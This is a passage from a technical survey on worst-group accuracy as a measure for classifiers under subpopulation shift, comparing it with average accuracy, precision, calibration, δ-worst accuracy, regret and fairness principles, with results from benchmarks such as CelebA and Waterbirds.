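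Separate thresholds can also help when the groups are people. Gittlin (2025, *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*) gave men and women different thresholds for predicting credit-card default, and worst-group balanced accuracy for logistic regression rose from 59.2% to 68.3%. Gittlin didn't compare this with a single tuned threshold for everybody, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using separate thresholds for each sex.

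### Scoring the whole curve

Since a developer can move any classifier along its curve, comparing methods by WGA alone partly compares where their thresholds happen to be. Seo and Han propose to score the whole curve instead. For each required average accuracy $c$, they find the highest WGA that scaling can reach while keeping the average at or above $c$, then take the mean over all $c$ from 0 to 1:

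$$\text{coverage}=\int_0^1\ \max_{s\,:\,\mathrm{Avg}(s)\ge c}\ \mathrm{WGA}(s)\;dc$$

In the table, Just Train Twice has more than double the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, but its coverage is 5.7 points lower. It has moved to a different point on a worse trade-off curve. Group DRO still leads ordinary training by 4.3 points, which a single factor per class can't explain.

The integral gives a lot of weight to average-accuracy requirements that hardly anyone would set. For ordinary training on CelebA, the point with the highest WGA has an average accuracy of about 92%, so every requirement below 92% contributes the same peak WGA. These requirements account for more than nine tenths of the score, and the part of the curve where a developer has to trade WGA against average accuracy counts for very little. It would be more useful to report the curve itself, or the part above some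 acceptable average accuracy.

### Which shifts the methods help with

Yang and colleagues examined the gains and drawbacks on a much larger scale in SubpopBench, their benchmark of 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset, then repeated the best one with three random seeds.

They sorted the datasets by the dominant kind of shift. These kinds include spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation, where the test data contain attribute values absent from training. To see where improvements came from, they divided each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier and balanced the training of one part at a time. The table shows the change in WGA, in points, compared with ordinary training.

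| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing helps a lot with spurious correlation and class imbalance, and almost all of the gain comes from the final classifier. This agrees with the scaling results, where changing only the last step of the decision was enough.

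The failure on attribute imbalance is less clear, because missing attribute labels explain at least part of it. These experiments hid the attribute labels, so methods that normally balance groups could only balance classes. The three classes in MultiNLI are already the same size, so there was nothing to balance, and the best method beat ordinary training by 0.4 points. With attribute labels, group DRO beat ordinary training by 9.2 points.

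Hidden labels did much less harm in choosing a model. For each training run, Yang and colleagues compared stopping points chosen using various validation scores with the one that had the best test WGA. Relative to that best point, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered test WGA by an average of 2.4 points over the 12 datasets, while stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2. On CheXpert, the chest X-ray set, the losses were 0.4 and 30.9 points. Worst-class accuracy was the best guide on ten of the 12 datasets, though on CelebA using it still lowered test WGA by 5.0 points.

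### Precision and calibration

WGA measures how many members of each group the classifier gets right, but people who receive an answer often want to know how likely it is to be correct. For a given class, that likelihood is precision, the share of cases assigned to the class that really belong to it.

Suppose 10,000 people have an X-ray and 1,000 of them are ill. A developer can run the same network with a strict or a lenient threshold.

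| | Strict: flagged as ill | Strict: cleared | Lenient: flagged as ill | Lenient: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ill people | 600 | 400 | 900 | 100 |
| 9,000 healthy people | 180 | 8,820 | 900 | 8,100 |

With the two classes as groups, the lenient threshold raises WGA from 60% to 90%. But precision for "ill" drops from 77% (600 of 780) to 50% (900 of 1,800), so half of the people it flags are healthy. If $\pi$ is the share of ill people, and TPR and TNR are the true-positive and true-negative rates, then

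$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}$$

Unlike WGA, precision depends on the proportions of ill and healthy people. If half the people were ill, the lenient threshold would have a precision of 90%. A developer who looks at a balanced test set could easily miss how many false alarms the classifier will raise where illness is rare.

Yang and colleagues found that as WGA rises, worst-class precision, the lowest precision of any class, tends to fall. Calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right, also tends to get worse. They call the conflict between WGA and such measures a fundamental tradeoff, but their results are more varied. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO when attribute labels were available and the researchers chose the models by test WGA. A lower calibration error is better.

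| Ordinary training → group DRO | WGA | Average accuracy | Worst-class precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.0% | 95.1 → 91.4% | 76.4 → 61.5% | 3.3 → 8.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.7 → 70.6% | 85.4 → 81.8% | 57.8 → 49.6% | 8.1 → 12.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 → 76.0% | 80.9 → 81.1% | 76.0 → 74.7% | 8.1 → 9.8% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 78.6% | 84.1 → 88.8% | 60.7 → 70.9% | 12.9 → 9.1% |

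The conflict is clear on CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds all the measures improve. Half of the landbirds in the Waterbirds test set are on water, and a network that relies on the background mistakes many of them for waterbirds. Weakening that reliance removes these false positives as well as the missed waterbirds, so precision and WGA rise together.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) in the same experiments helps show whether group DRO learned better features or just moved the decision threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random member of a class gets a higher score for that class than a random non-member, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised AUROC from 91.0% to 95.5% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 98.4% to 98.1% on CelebA. This suggests a real improvement on Waterbirds and a moved threshold on CelebA. The CelebA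 evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test set has so few blond men that ranking them much better would barely change the overall AUROC.

The conflict with calibration comes from the choice of target distribution. Non-blond people outnumber blond people in CelebA by 5.7 to 1. Among photographs whose visible evidence favors neither class, about 15% would show blond hair, but a network trained as if the classes were equally common would give each a 50% probability of blond hair. Its probabilities would be correct only for a balanced population. Class-specific scaling can avoid this miscalibration if the developer applies the scaling factors only to the decision and still reports the original probabilities.

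### When one group has noisy labels

Taking the minimum causes trouble when one group's labels are unreliable. Imagine a test set with patients from several hospitals, where the groups are the hospitals and one of them has recorded 30% of its yes-or-no diagnoses wrongly, at random. A classifier with a true accuracy of $t$ on those patients agrees with the recorded diagnosis when it is right and the record is right, or when both are wrong:

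$$\text{measured accuracy}=0.7\,t+0.3\,(1-t)=0.3+0.4\,t$$

A perfect classifier scores 70% at the noisy hospital, so WGA can't rise above about 70%, apart from chance variation in the test sample, however accurate the classifier is at the other hospitals. A ten-point gain in true accuracy at the noisy hospital also raises its score by only four points.

Much less label noise is enough to distort the measured accuracy of a very small group. CelebA has about 67,000 training photographs of men who aren't blond. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of them as blond, those errors would make up nearly half of the 1,387 photographs recorded as blond men. A classifier that always recognised the true hair colour would get only about 52% of that group right, and it could improve that score only by calling more non-blond men blond.

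Label noise can also mislead training. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested this on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, with 20% of the training labels flipped in the first. No model could fit the flipped labels, so that group always had the highest loss. Group DRO ended up training on it alone, even though the clean group of 100 examples most needed the training.

The usual remedy is to compare groups by regret, or excess risk, which is the model's loss on a group minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on it. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with two groups and two models in which minimising the worst loss selects the model with a worst regret of 0.21 over the one with a worst regret of 0.03. However, the lowest achievable loss is normally unknown, as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation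 of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) points out. The benefit also depends on noise. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), a method based on regret had lower regret than group DRO on CelebA when noise was added to some groups, but slightly higher regret without the added noise.

### Losses that the minimum ignores

Levelling down, a term Tomar takes from Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023), means worsening results for the better-off without improving them for the worse-off. It doesn't lower WGA as long as the better-served groups stay above the worst one, because WGA depends only on the worst group's accuracy. It would even improve scores on measures of the gap between groups.

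On Waterbirds, Seo and Han report nearly the same WGA for subsampling the groups (86.5%) and reweighting them (86.1%). Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, was 87.3% for subsampling and 95.1% for reweighting. Landbirds on land make up 73% of that average, so their accuracy must have been at most 87.6% with subsampling and at least 93.3% with reweighting. Subsampling was therefore more than five points less accurate than reweighting on the largest group, a loss that WGA does not reflect. Seo and Han attribute the loss to the 95% of training images that subsampling discards.

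Levelling down lowers WGA only if the worst group also loses accuracy, as it did with the equalised-odds thresholds in Tomar's audit. Reporting average accuracy next to WGA reveals the other cases, provided the groups losing accuracy are large enough to affect the average.

### The price of a guarantee

Defenders of worst-group training can reply that the developer accepted a lower average in exchange for a guarantee. WGA is a lower bound on accuracy for every mixture of the groups, while average accuracy describes only one mixture. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which the groups are patients who have had different combinations of tests. The proportions in the training data reflect which tests doctors ordered, and these may change as clinical practice changes. A model tuned to the old proportions could then do badly.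 Group DRO gives up some accuracy on the old proportions to protect against the worst new ones.

Whether the trade-off is reasonable depends on how far the group proportions are likely to move. On CelebA, scaling the ordinary network lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points and raised WGA by 47.6 points. Blond men make up 0.9% of the test set. If their share grew and the other groups kept the same relative proportions, the scaled network would have the higher average accuracy once blond men made up about 7% of the photographs. A developer who expects a much smaller increase has little reason to accept the lower average accuracy, unless errors on blond men matter more than other errors. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that methods for subpopulation shift could do more harm than good where a user needs the highest overall accuracy.

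The price is not fixed, however. In the SubpopBench results, group DRO cost between three and four points of average accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments and nothing on MultiNLI. (The gain on Waterbirds reflects its pooled test set.)

Newer studies mostly find that raising WGA lowers average accuracy only slightly, at least when the method doesn't discard data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines methods that keep a trained network's features and retrain only the final classifier. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the average accuracy of these methods was generally similar to that of ordinary training. The choice of class-balancing method also affected average accuracy much less than WGA, except that cutting the data down to equal class sizes consistently lowered the average.

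*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that its variant of group DRO had both the highest average accuracy (71.5%) and the highest WGA (61.3%) of the methods compared on Adult, a US income dataset. But that test included a shift in education, so it doesn't show whether the method would lower average accuracy if the population stayed the same.

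The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training. Minority groups gained accuracy, but confidence fell for the majority groups, and sometimes their accuracy did too. Most of these networks had only 800 training images, so the losses may be greater than with the larger standard datasets.

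## Which measure fits when the deployed population is not balanced?

Most populations a classifier is used on are neither balanced nor made up entirely of its worst group. The right measure depends mainly on what the developer knows about the group proportions in the deployed population and on whether the groups are people with a claim to good treatment.

### Known proportions

A developer who knows the deployment proportions $q_g$ can weight the group accuracies by them to get $\mathrm{Acc}_q(f)$, the accuracy to expect in deployment. Choosing by worst-group accuracy (WGA) instead can select a classifier that is less accurate in deployment. For example, when the small group makes up 10% of the deployed population, classifier C has a higher WGA than A but is 11 points less accurate overall.

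Any test set with enough examples of each group will do. If it has $n_g$ independent examples of group $g$, the standard error of the weighted accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_g q_g^2\,\frac{\mathrm{acc}_g(1-\mathrm{acc}_g)}{n_g}}$$

so uncertainty about a rare group counts for little. The accuracy of the 2019 CelebA network on 180 blond men has a standard error of 3.7 points. That adds about 0.03 points of uncertainty to the forecast if blond men make up 0.9% of the population, and 0.9 points if they make up a quarter.

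### Estimating the proportions from unlabelled data

Developers often have inputs from the new population before they have labels. A hospital that installs a diagnostic program will soon have thousands of X-rays, but confirmed diagnoses may take months. Sun and colleagues' method, test-time label-shift adaptation, uses the unlabeled inputs to estimate the new proportions of each pair of label and attribute. It assumes that the inputs for each pair have the same distribution as in training.

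The problem is circular. Bayes' rule can correct the network's group probabilities once the developer knows the new proportions, and the average of the corrected probabilities would reveal those proportions. The method therefore starts from the training proportions $p_g$ and alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation–maximisation (EM):

1. For each unlabelled input $x_n$, correct the group probabilities with the current estimate $\pi$ of the new proportions:

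$$r_{n,g}=\frac{\pi_g\,P_{\text{train}}(g\mid x_n)/p_g}{\sum_h \pi_h\,P_{\text{train}}(h\mid x_n)/p_h}$$

2. Average the corrected probabilities over all $N$ inputs to get a new estimate:

$$\pi_g\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} r_{n,g}$$

Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the training data, and inputs are either light or dark. In the first group 80% of inputs are light, and in the second 80% are dark. In the new population the groups are equally common, so half the inputs are dark. The estimate of the second group's share starts at 10%, rises to 16.7%, 24.7% and 32.1% in the first three rounds, and converges to 50%. Counting the network's original answers would give an estimate of 0%, because at the training proportions even a dark input has only a 31% probability of coming from the second group, so the network would assign every input to the first.

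Sun and colleagues point out that, under weak conditions, there is a single best estimate and the procedure can find it. The inputs must carry some information about the group, because if both groups were 50% dark, every mixture would fit the data equally well.

The method was tested on coloured digits, with 0–4 as one class, 5–9 as the other, and red or green as the attribute. The 21 test distributions ranged from a perfect match between colour and class to a perfect match in reverse, and the training data were close to the first extreme. With ordinary training, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) fell steadily as the test distribution moved away from the training data. Networks trained on balanced groups, or with a correction for the group prior, had a roughly constant AUROC because they mostly ignored colour.

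The adapted networks did better than both, except in the middle of the range, where colour and class were unrelated. There they only matched the networks that ignored colour. Using 512 unlabelled images instead of 64 to estimate the proportions brought the results closer to those with the true proportions.

The pattern was much the same on CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. A simple classifier predicted sex from the X-ray features more reliably than it detected the fluid (AUROC of 97.3% versus 86.1%).

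These tests suit the method well. Each shift was created by changing only the group proportions, so the method's main assumption held by construction. At both ends of the range, the attribute alone also determines the label, so knowing the new proportions is unusually useful.

### What a classifier loses by ignoring the attribute

The adaptation results support the objection that classifiers that ignore a spurious attribute discard information that could be useful in deployment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) makes the same argument about unstable features generally. It proposes using the predictions of an invariant classifier, which relies only on stable features, to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in a new setting.

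Suppose a disease affects 1% of one group of patients and 20% of a second group of the same size, and a test is correct for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people in both groups. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 8% in the first group and 69% in the second. A program that knows each patient's group and maximises accuracy will therefore follow the test in the second group but clear everybody in the first, which raises accuracy there from 90% to 99% but misses every ill patient.

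| Rule | Overall accuracy | WGA over pairs of diagnosis and group |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the test in both groups | 90% | 90% |
| Also use the patient's group | 94.5% | 0% |

The second rule is more accurate for this population, but it misses every ill person in the first group. If a missed illness does more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does, plain accuracy is the wrong objective even if the developer knows the proportions exactly. The developer would also have to weight the errors by their harm.

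Rules may also forbid using the attribute. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using it violates some ideas of equal treatment, but reply that people often want equal treatment so that a model performs well in very different populations. Adaptation, they say, can achieve this. The medical example shows why that reply may not satisfy a patient in the first group.

The method also has technical limits. It needs calibrated probabilities and attribute labels for training, although a preliminary experiment gave good WGA with up to 90% of the attribute labels missing. It can't correct for a change in the images themselves, such as a new scanner. It also doesn't always improve average accuracy, even when its assumption is plausible. It raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds, where the test proportions differ greatly from training, but reached only 85.0% on CivilComments, compared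 with 88.0% for ordinary training. The researchers attribute the CivilComments result to the largest group being even more common in the test set than in training, which helped ordinary training because it had learned features suited to that group.

Recent work extends the approach from predictions to fairness and evaluation. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates how common the positive class is within each known group, again from unlabelled data. It finds that equalised odds needs no adaptation under this shift, while equal precision across groups can be lost. WGA over label-attribute pairs needs no adaptation either, because it too depends on error rates within each pair, which stay fixed. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the ROC curve and the area under it for an unlabelled target population, with confidence intervals.

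### Roughly known proportions

A developer may have a reasonable guess about the population without trusting it completely. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, propose a measure for this case. It takes a reference mixture $r$ and finds the lowest accuracy over all mixtures $g$ within a distance $\delta$ of it:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{acc}_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad D(g,r)\le\delta$$

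At $\delta=0$ this $\delta$-worst accuracy is the ordinary accuracy on the reference mixture. As $\delta$ grows it falls towards WGA, which it reaches once the worst group can make up the whole population. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(g,r)=\sum_i g_i\ln\frac{g_i}{r_i}$$

With this distance, we get the worst mixture by multiplying each reference share by $\exp(-\mathrm{acc}_i/\lambda)$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A larger $\delta$ means a smaller $\lambda$, which moves more weight to groups with low accuracy.

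Values of $\delta$ are hard to interpret on their own, so the first row of the table gives the largest share that the worst of four groups can have at each value if the other three are equally common. The remaining rows give Wei and colleagues' results for CelebA, with the uniform mixture as the reference. DROPS, their own method, rescales a trained network's class scores.

| CelebA | Uniform mixture | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | WGA |
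|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the worst group | 25% | 39% | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 73.8% | 66.0% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.0% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| DROPS | 89.1% | 86.8% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

Just Train Twice and DROPS are level on WGA, since their 0.3-point difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. DROPS is 4 points ahead on the uniform mixture and keeps a smaller lead at every $\delta$ in the table. A developer therefore has some reason to prefer DROPS unless they expect the deployed population to consist almost entirely of the worst group.

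Intermediate values of $\delta$ also help when WGA is too low to distinguish between methods. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class had 100 times as many training images as its rarest, ordinary training and another method both got 0% on their worst class. At $\delta=1$, ordinary training scored 6.5% and the other method scored 3.4%.

The choice of reference can matter more than $\delta$. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 95.3% at the CelebA training proportions, so moving to the uniform mixture lowers accuracy by 14 points even when $\delta$ is zero. With the training proportions as the reference, a $\delta$ of 0.05 would let the share of blond men rise from 0.9% to only about 5%. If they are the worst group and the other groups keep their relative sizes, accuracy would still be about 93%. A developer who uses the uniform mixture by default is therefore already assuming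 a large shift.

Wei and colleagues also show that the best classifier for this measure is the prior correction described earlier, with the least favourable mixture within distance $\delta$ as its target. This result holds when the groups are the classes, the reference is uniform and the loss meets certain conditions.

### Unknown proportions and changes within groups

If a developer knows nothing about the group proportions in deployment, WGA is the highest accuracy a given classifier can guarantee for every mixture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* allows a limit on how far the proportions can shift, but drops that limit in its experiments because work on spurious correlations normally assumes no reliable knowledge of the proportions.

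The guarantee still fails if the data within a group change, and the experiments in that paper show how badly. The researchers altered the smallest group in three datasets. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training but wore glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In the coloured digits, the researchers rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees. Each cell below gives WGA on the original data, then on the altered data.

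| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 → 91.7% | 89.3 → 59.8% | 73.1 → 65.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.2 → 89.2% | 80.7 → 50.3% | 59.8 → 28.0% |
| PDE | 90.3 → 84.4% | 91.0 → 56.3% | 72.6 → 65.3% |
| The paper's own method | 90.8 → 93.7% | 90.4 → 72.1% | 73.6 → 71.8% |

PDE starts with a group-balanced subset of the data and adds more in stages. The paper describes PDE's drop in worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 34.7%, but this is 34.7 percentage points, or a relative drop of 38%. PDE's average accuracy on CelebA, weighted by the training proportions, did not reflect the drop, falling only from 92.0% to 91.6%. PDE's worst-group result after the alteration is noisy, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points across three runs, but group DRO and deep feature reweighting also lost about 30 points each.

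The rise for two methods on Waterbirds comes from labelling errors in the original dataset, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". With the labels corrected, both methods did better on the original data than on the altered data, as one would expect.

Their own method trains the network to handle changes within groups as well as between them. During training, it shifts the network's internal representation of each example a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. The maximum distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because a small sample represents its group less reliably. At the usual Waterbirds counts, the method can shift waterbirds on land about eight times as far as landbirds on land. It helped, but still lost 18.3 points on CelebA.

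### Groups absent from training

A deployed classifier may also be given examples from a group that was absent from its training data. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data, keeping it in the test set, and averaging the results over the removed groups. With a group missing, Group DRO's WGA fell from 87.3% to 42.3% on Waterbirds and from 91.0% to 67.8% on CelebA. Group DRO raises a group's weight in response to its training loss, so it cannot do this for a group with no training examples.

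Their alternative, compositional risk minimisation, tries to infer the missing group from the others. It assumes that the log-probability of an image is the sum of one term for the label, one for the attribute, and a constant for each group. If waterbirds on land are missing, the other three groups then determine what they look like:

$$\ln p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})=\ln p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})+\ln p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})-\ln p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})+\text{constant}$$

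The method estimates the missing group's constant from the training data and then treats all four groups as equally common. With a group missing, its worst-group accuracy was 78.7% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA, each about 7 points lower than with all groups present. Without the estimated constant, worst-group accuracy fell to 55.7% and 58.9%.

Mahajan and colleagues prove that the inference works only for certain missing combinations. If the training data contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, there would be no way to separate the effect of the bird from that of the background, so the inference would not work for the other two groups. It also does not work for a background that never appears in training, such as snow.

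An evaluator can't compute accuracy for a group without examples of it, so a reported WGA doesn't measure performance on that group. In the WILDS collection, Koh and colleagues typically judge a model by its worst group when the test groups all appear in training and only their proportions change. When the test data come from new sources, such as a hospital outside the training set, they typically use average performance on the new data. Some tasks combine both kinds of shift. For the satellite-image task, they test on later years than those in training and report accuracy on the worst region.

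### WGA as a standard of what each group is owed

Besides hedging against an unknown population, WGA can be used for fairness, a reason that needs no assumptions about future proportions. If the groups are groups of people, each may have a claim to a classifier that works for its members, however few they are. A hospital that knows exactly how many patients of each ethnicity it will treat could still reasonably choose the diagnostic program with the highest WGA.

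This argument doesn't apply to waterbirds on land, which have no claim to correct classification. It also works best when the groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, either alone or combined with the label, as with ill women or innocent men.

*M²FGB* (2025) describes WGA over sensitive groups as a Rawlsian measure, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents this maximin principle alongside two alternatives. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' benefits but gives extra weight to the worst-off. Sufficientarianism requires every group's benefit to be above some threshold.

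With accuracy as the benefit, the three principles can favour different classifiers. Maximin chooses C, with 84% in both groups, over B, with 95% and 79%. For two groups, prioritarianism ranks classifiers by

$$k\times\text{lower accuracy}+\text{higher accuracy},\qquad k>1$$

which favours B if $k$ is below 2.2 and C if it is above. At $k=1$ the ranking would be the same as for group-balanced accuracy, and as $k$ grows it approaches the ranking by WGA. Under a threshold of 75%, B and C are both acceptable, and the developer can choose between them on other grounds.

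Maximising the lowest accuracy is also different from making accuracies equal. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) argues for minimising the largest group error and shows that no group does better under equal errors than under this minimax solution. If a classifier has the same error in every group, that error is also its largest, so it can't be below the smallest achievable maximum. No group's error under the minimax solution exceeds that maximum. Equalising errors can therefore make some groups worse off without making any group better off.

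Minimax fairness compares classifiers only by their highest group error, so a classifier with errors of 20%, 15% and 5% on three groups ties with one that has 20% on all three. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest error among the classifiers with the lowest maximum, then the third-highest, and so on.

Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% in the worst group and from 80% to 95% in the best, the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, reports that training for the worst group doesn't necessarily bring groups closer together, though some studies find that it also improves equalised odds.

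### Groups that differ in difficulty

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that it is often unreasonable to expect a model to be equally accurate for every group, though comparing groups by accuracy assumes that it is reasonable. Even a model that is the best possible for every group will usually be more accurate for some than for others, because the groups differ in their inputs or in how common the outcome is.

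Suppose a program is right about 95% of clear cases and 65% of borderline ones in each of two patient groups. If 10% of the first group's cases and 50% of the second group's are borderline, its accuracy is 92% in the first and 80% in the second. WGA is 80%, although the program is equally accurate for similar patients in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues suggest supplementing the unweighted comparison with a weighted one. Here, an evaluator could reweight the second group's patients so that 10% of them were borderline, and both groups would score 92%.

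The weighted comparison shows only whether similar cases get similar results, and the second group still gets two and a half times as many errors. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if the data are unrepresentative, both comparisons may be invalid without assumptions about how people came to be in the data. For example, a hospital may have confirmed diagnoses only for patients who could afford a further test.

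Minimax regret, the usual remedy for noisy labels, also accounts for the difference in difficulty, because it compares groups by regret, their loss above the lowest achievable. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* describes this as subtracting each distribution's intrinsic difficulty. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* shows why it matters with two distributions. In the first, the outcome is always 0.1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose a model must predict a single number for both, and the loss is the squared error. The second distribution has a loss of at least 0.25 whatever the prediction, so minimising the worst loss means predicting 0.5, which gives the second distribution zero regret and the first a regret of 0.16. Minimising the worst regret means predicting 0.3, which gives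 both a regret of 0.04.

Regret also provides a guarantee for unknown proportions. Under any mixture $q$, a classifier's shortfall against the best classifier for that mixture is at most its largest group regret:

$$V(q)-\mathrm{Acc}_q(f)\ \le\ \max_g\Bigl(\max_{f'}\mathrm{acc}_g(f')-\mathrm{acc}_g(f)\Bigr)$$

If A, B and C are the only classifiers available, the best accuracies are 99% on the large group and 84% on the small one. The largest regret is 24 points for A, 5 for B and 15 for C. B is therefore the choice under minimax regret, since it is never more than 5 points behind the best of the three, whatever the population. C is the choice under WGA, since it guarantees 84%, though it can be up to 15 points behind. C suits a developer who needs a minimum accuracy, while B suits one who wants to avoid falling far behind the best available classifier.

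Simulations in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) show the risk of relying on the average. The worst-case regret of a model fitted to the pooled data rose substantially as the mix of groups in the training data changed, and this model was more sensitive to the change than the three alternatives.

For the usual benchmark groups, however, the largest regret equals the worst-group error. Every member of a group defined by label and attribute has the same label, so a classifier that always predicts that label makes no errors on that group. The lowest achievable error is therefore zero in every group. This holds even if some labels are wrong, so using regret doesn't remove the limit that mislabelled photographs put on accuracy for blond men in CelebA. Regret becomes a distinct measure only when groups contain more than one label, as groups defined by sex or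 hospital do.

In those cases the lowest achievable loss is hard to know and depends on the available data. If a hospital records fewer useful measurements for one group of patients, that group will look inherently difficult, and regret will not count errors that better records could prevent.

A newer objection is that regret still compares groups in absolute units. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the choice of a shared model as a bargain between groups. They propose to compare the fraction of the possible improvement that each group gets over a baseline $f_0$, such as always predicting the average:

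$$\rho_g(f)=\frac{L_g(f_0)-L_g(f)}{L_g(f_0)-\min_{f'}L_g(f')}$$

The model with the highest minimum $\rho_g$ corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard rule in bargaining theory. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone, and the possible improvement is about ten times as large for non-white workers. The minimax-regret model achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose incomes it predicts worse than the baseline does. Maximising the smaller $\rho_g$ gives both groups 57%.

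Equalizing the fractions can increase one group's loss by more than it reduces the other's. If white workers can gain at most one unit and non-white workers ten, moving from the first solution to the second reduces the white workers' loss by about 1.3 units and increases the non-white workers' loss by about 2.5. The result also depends on the baseline, and the fraction becomes unstable when a group has almost nothing to gain. But unlike minimax regret, the criterion ensures that no group does worse than the baseline.
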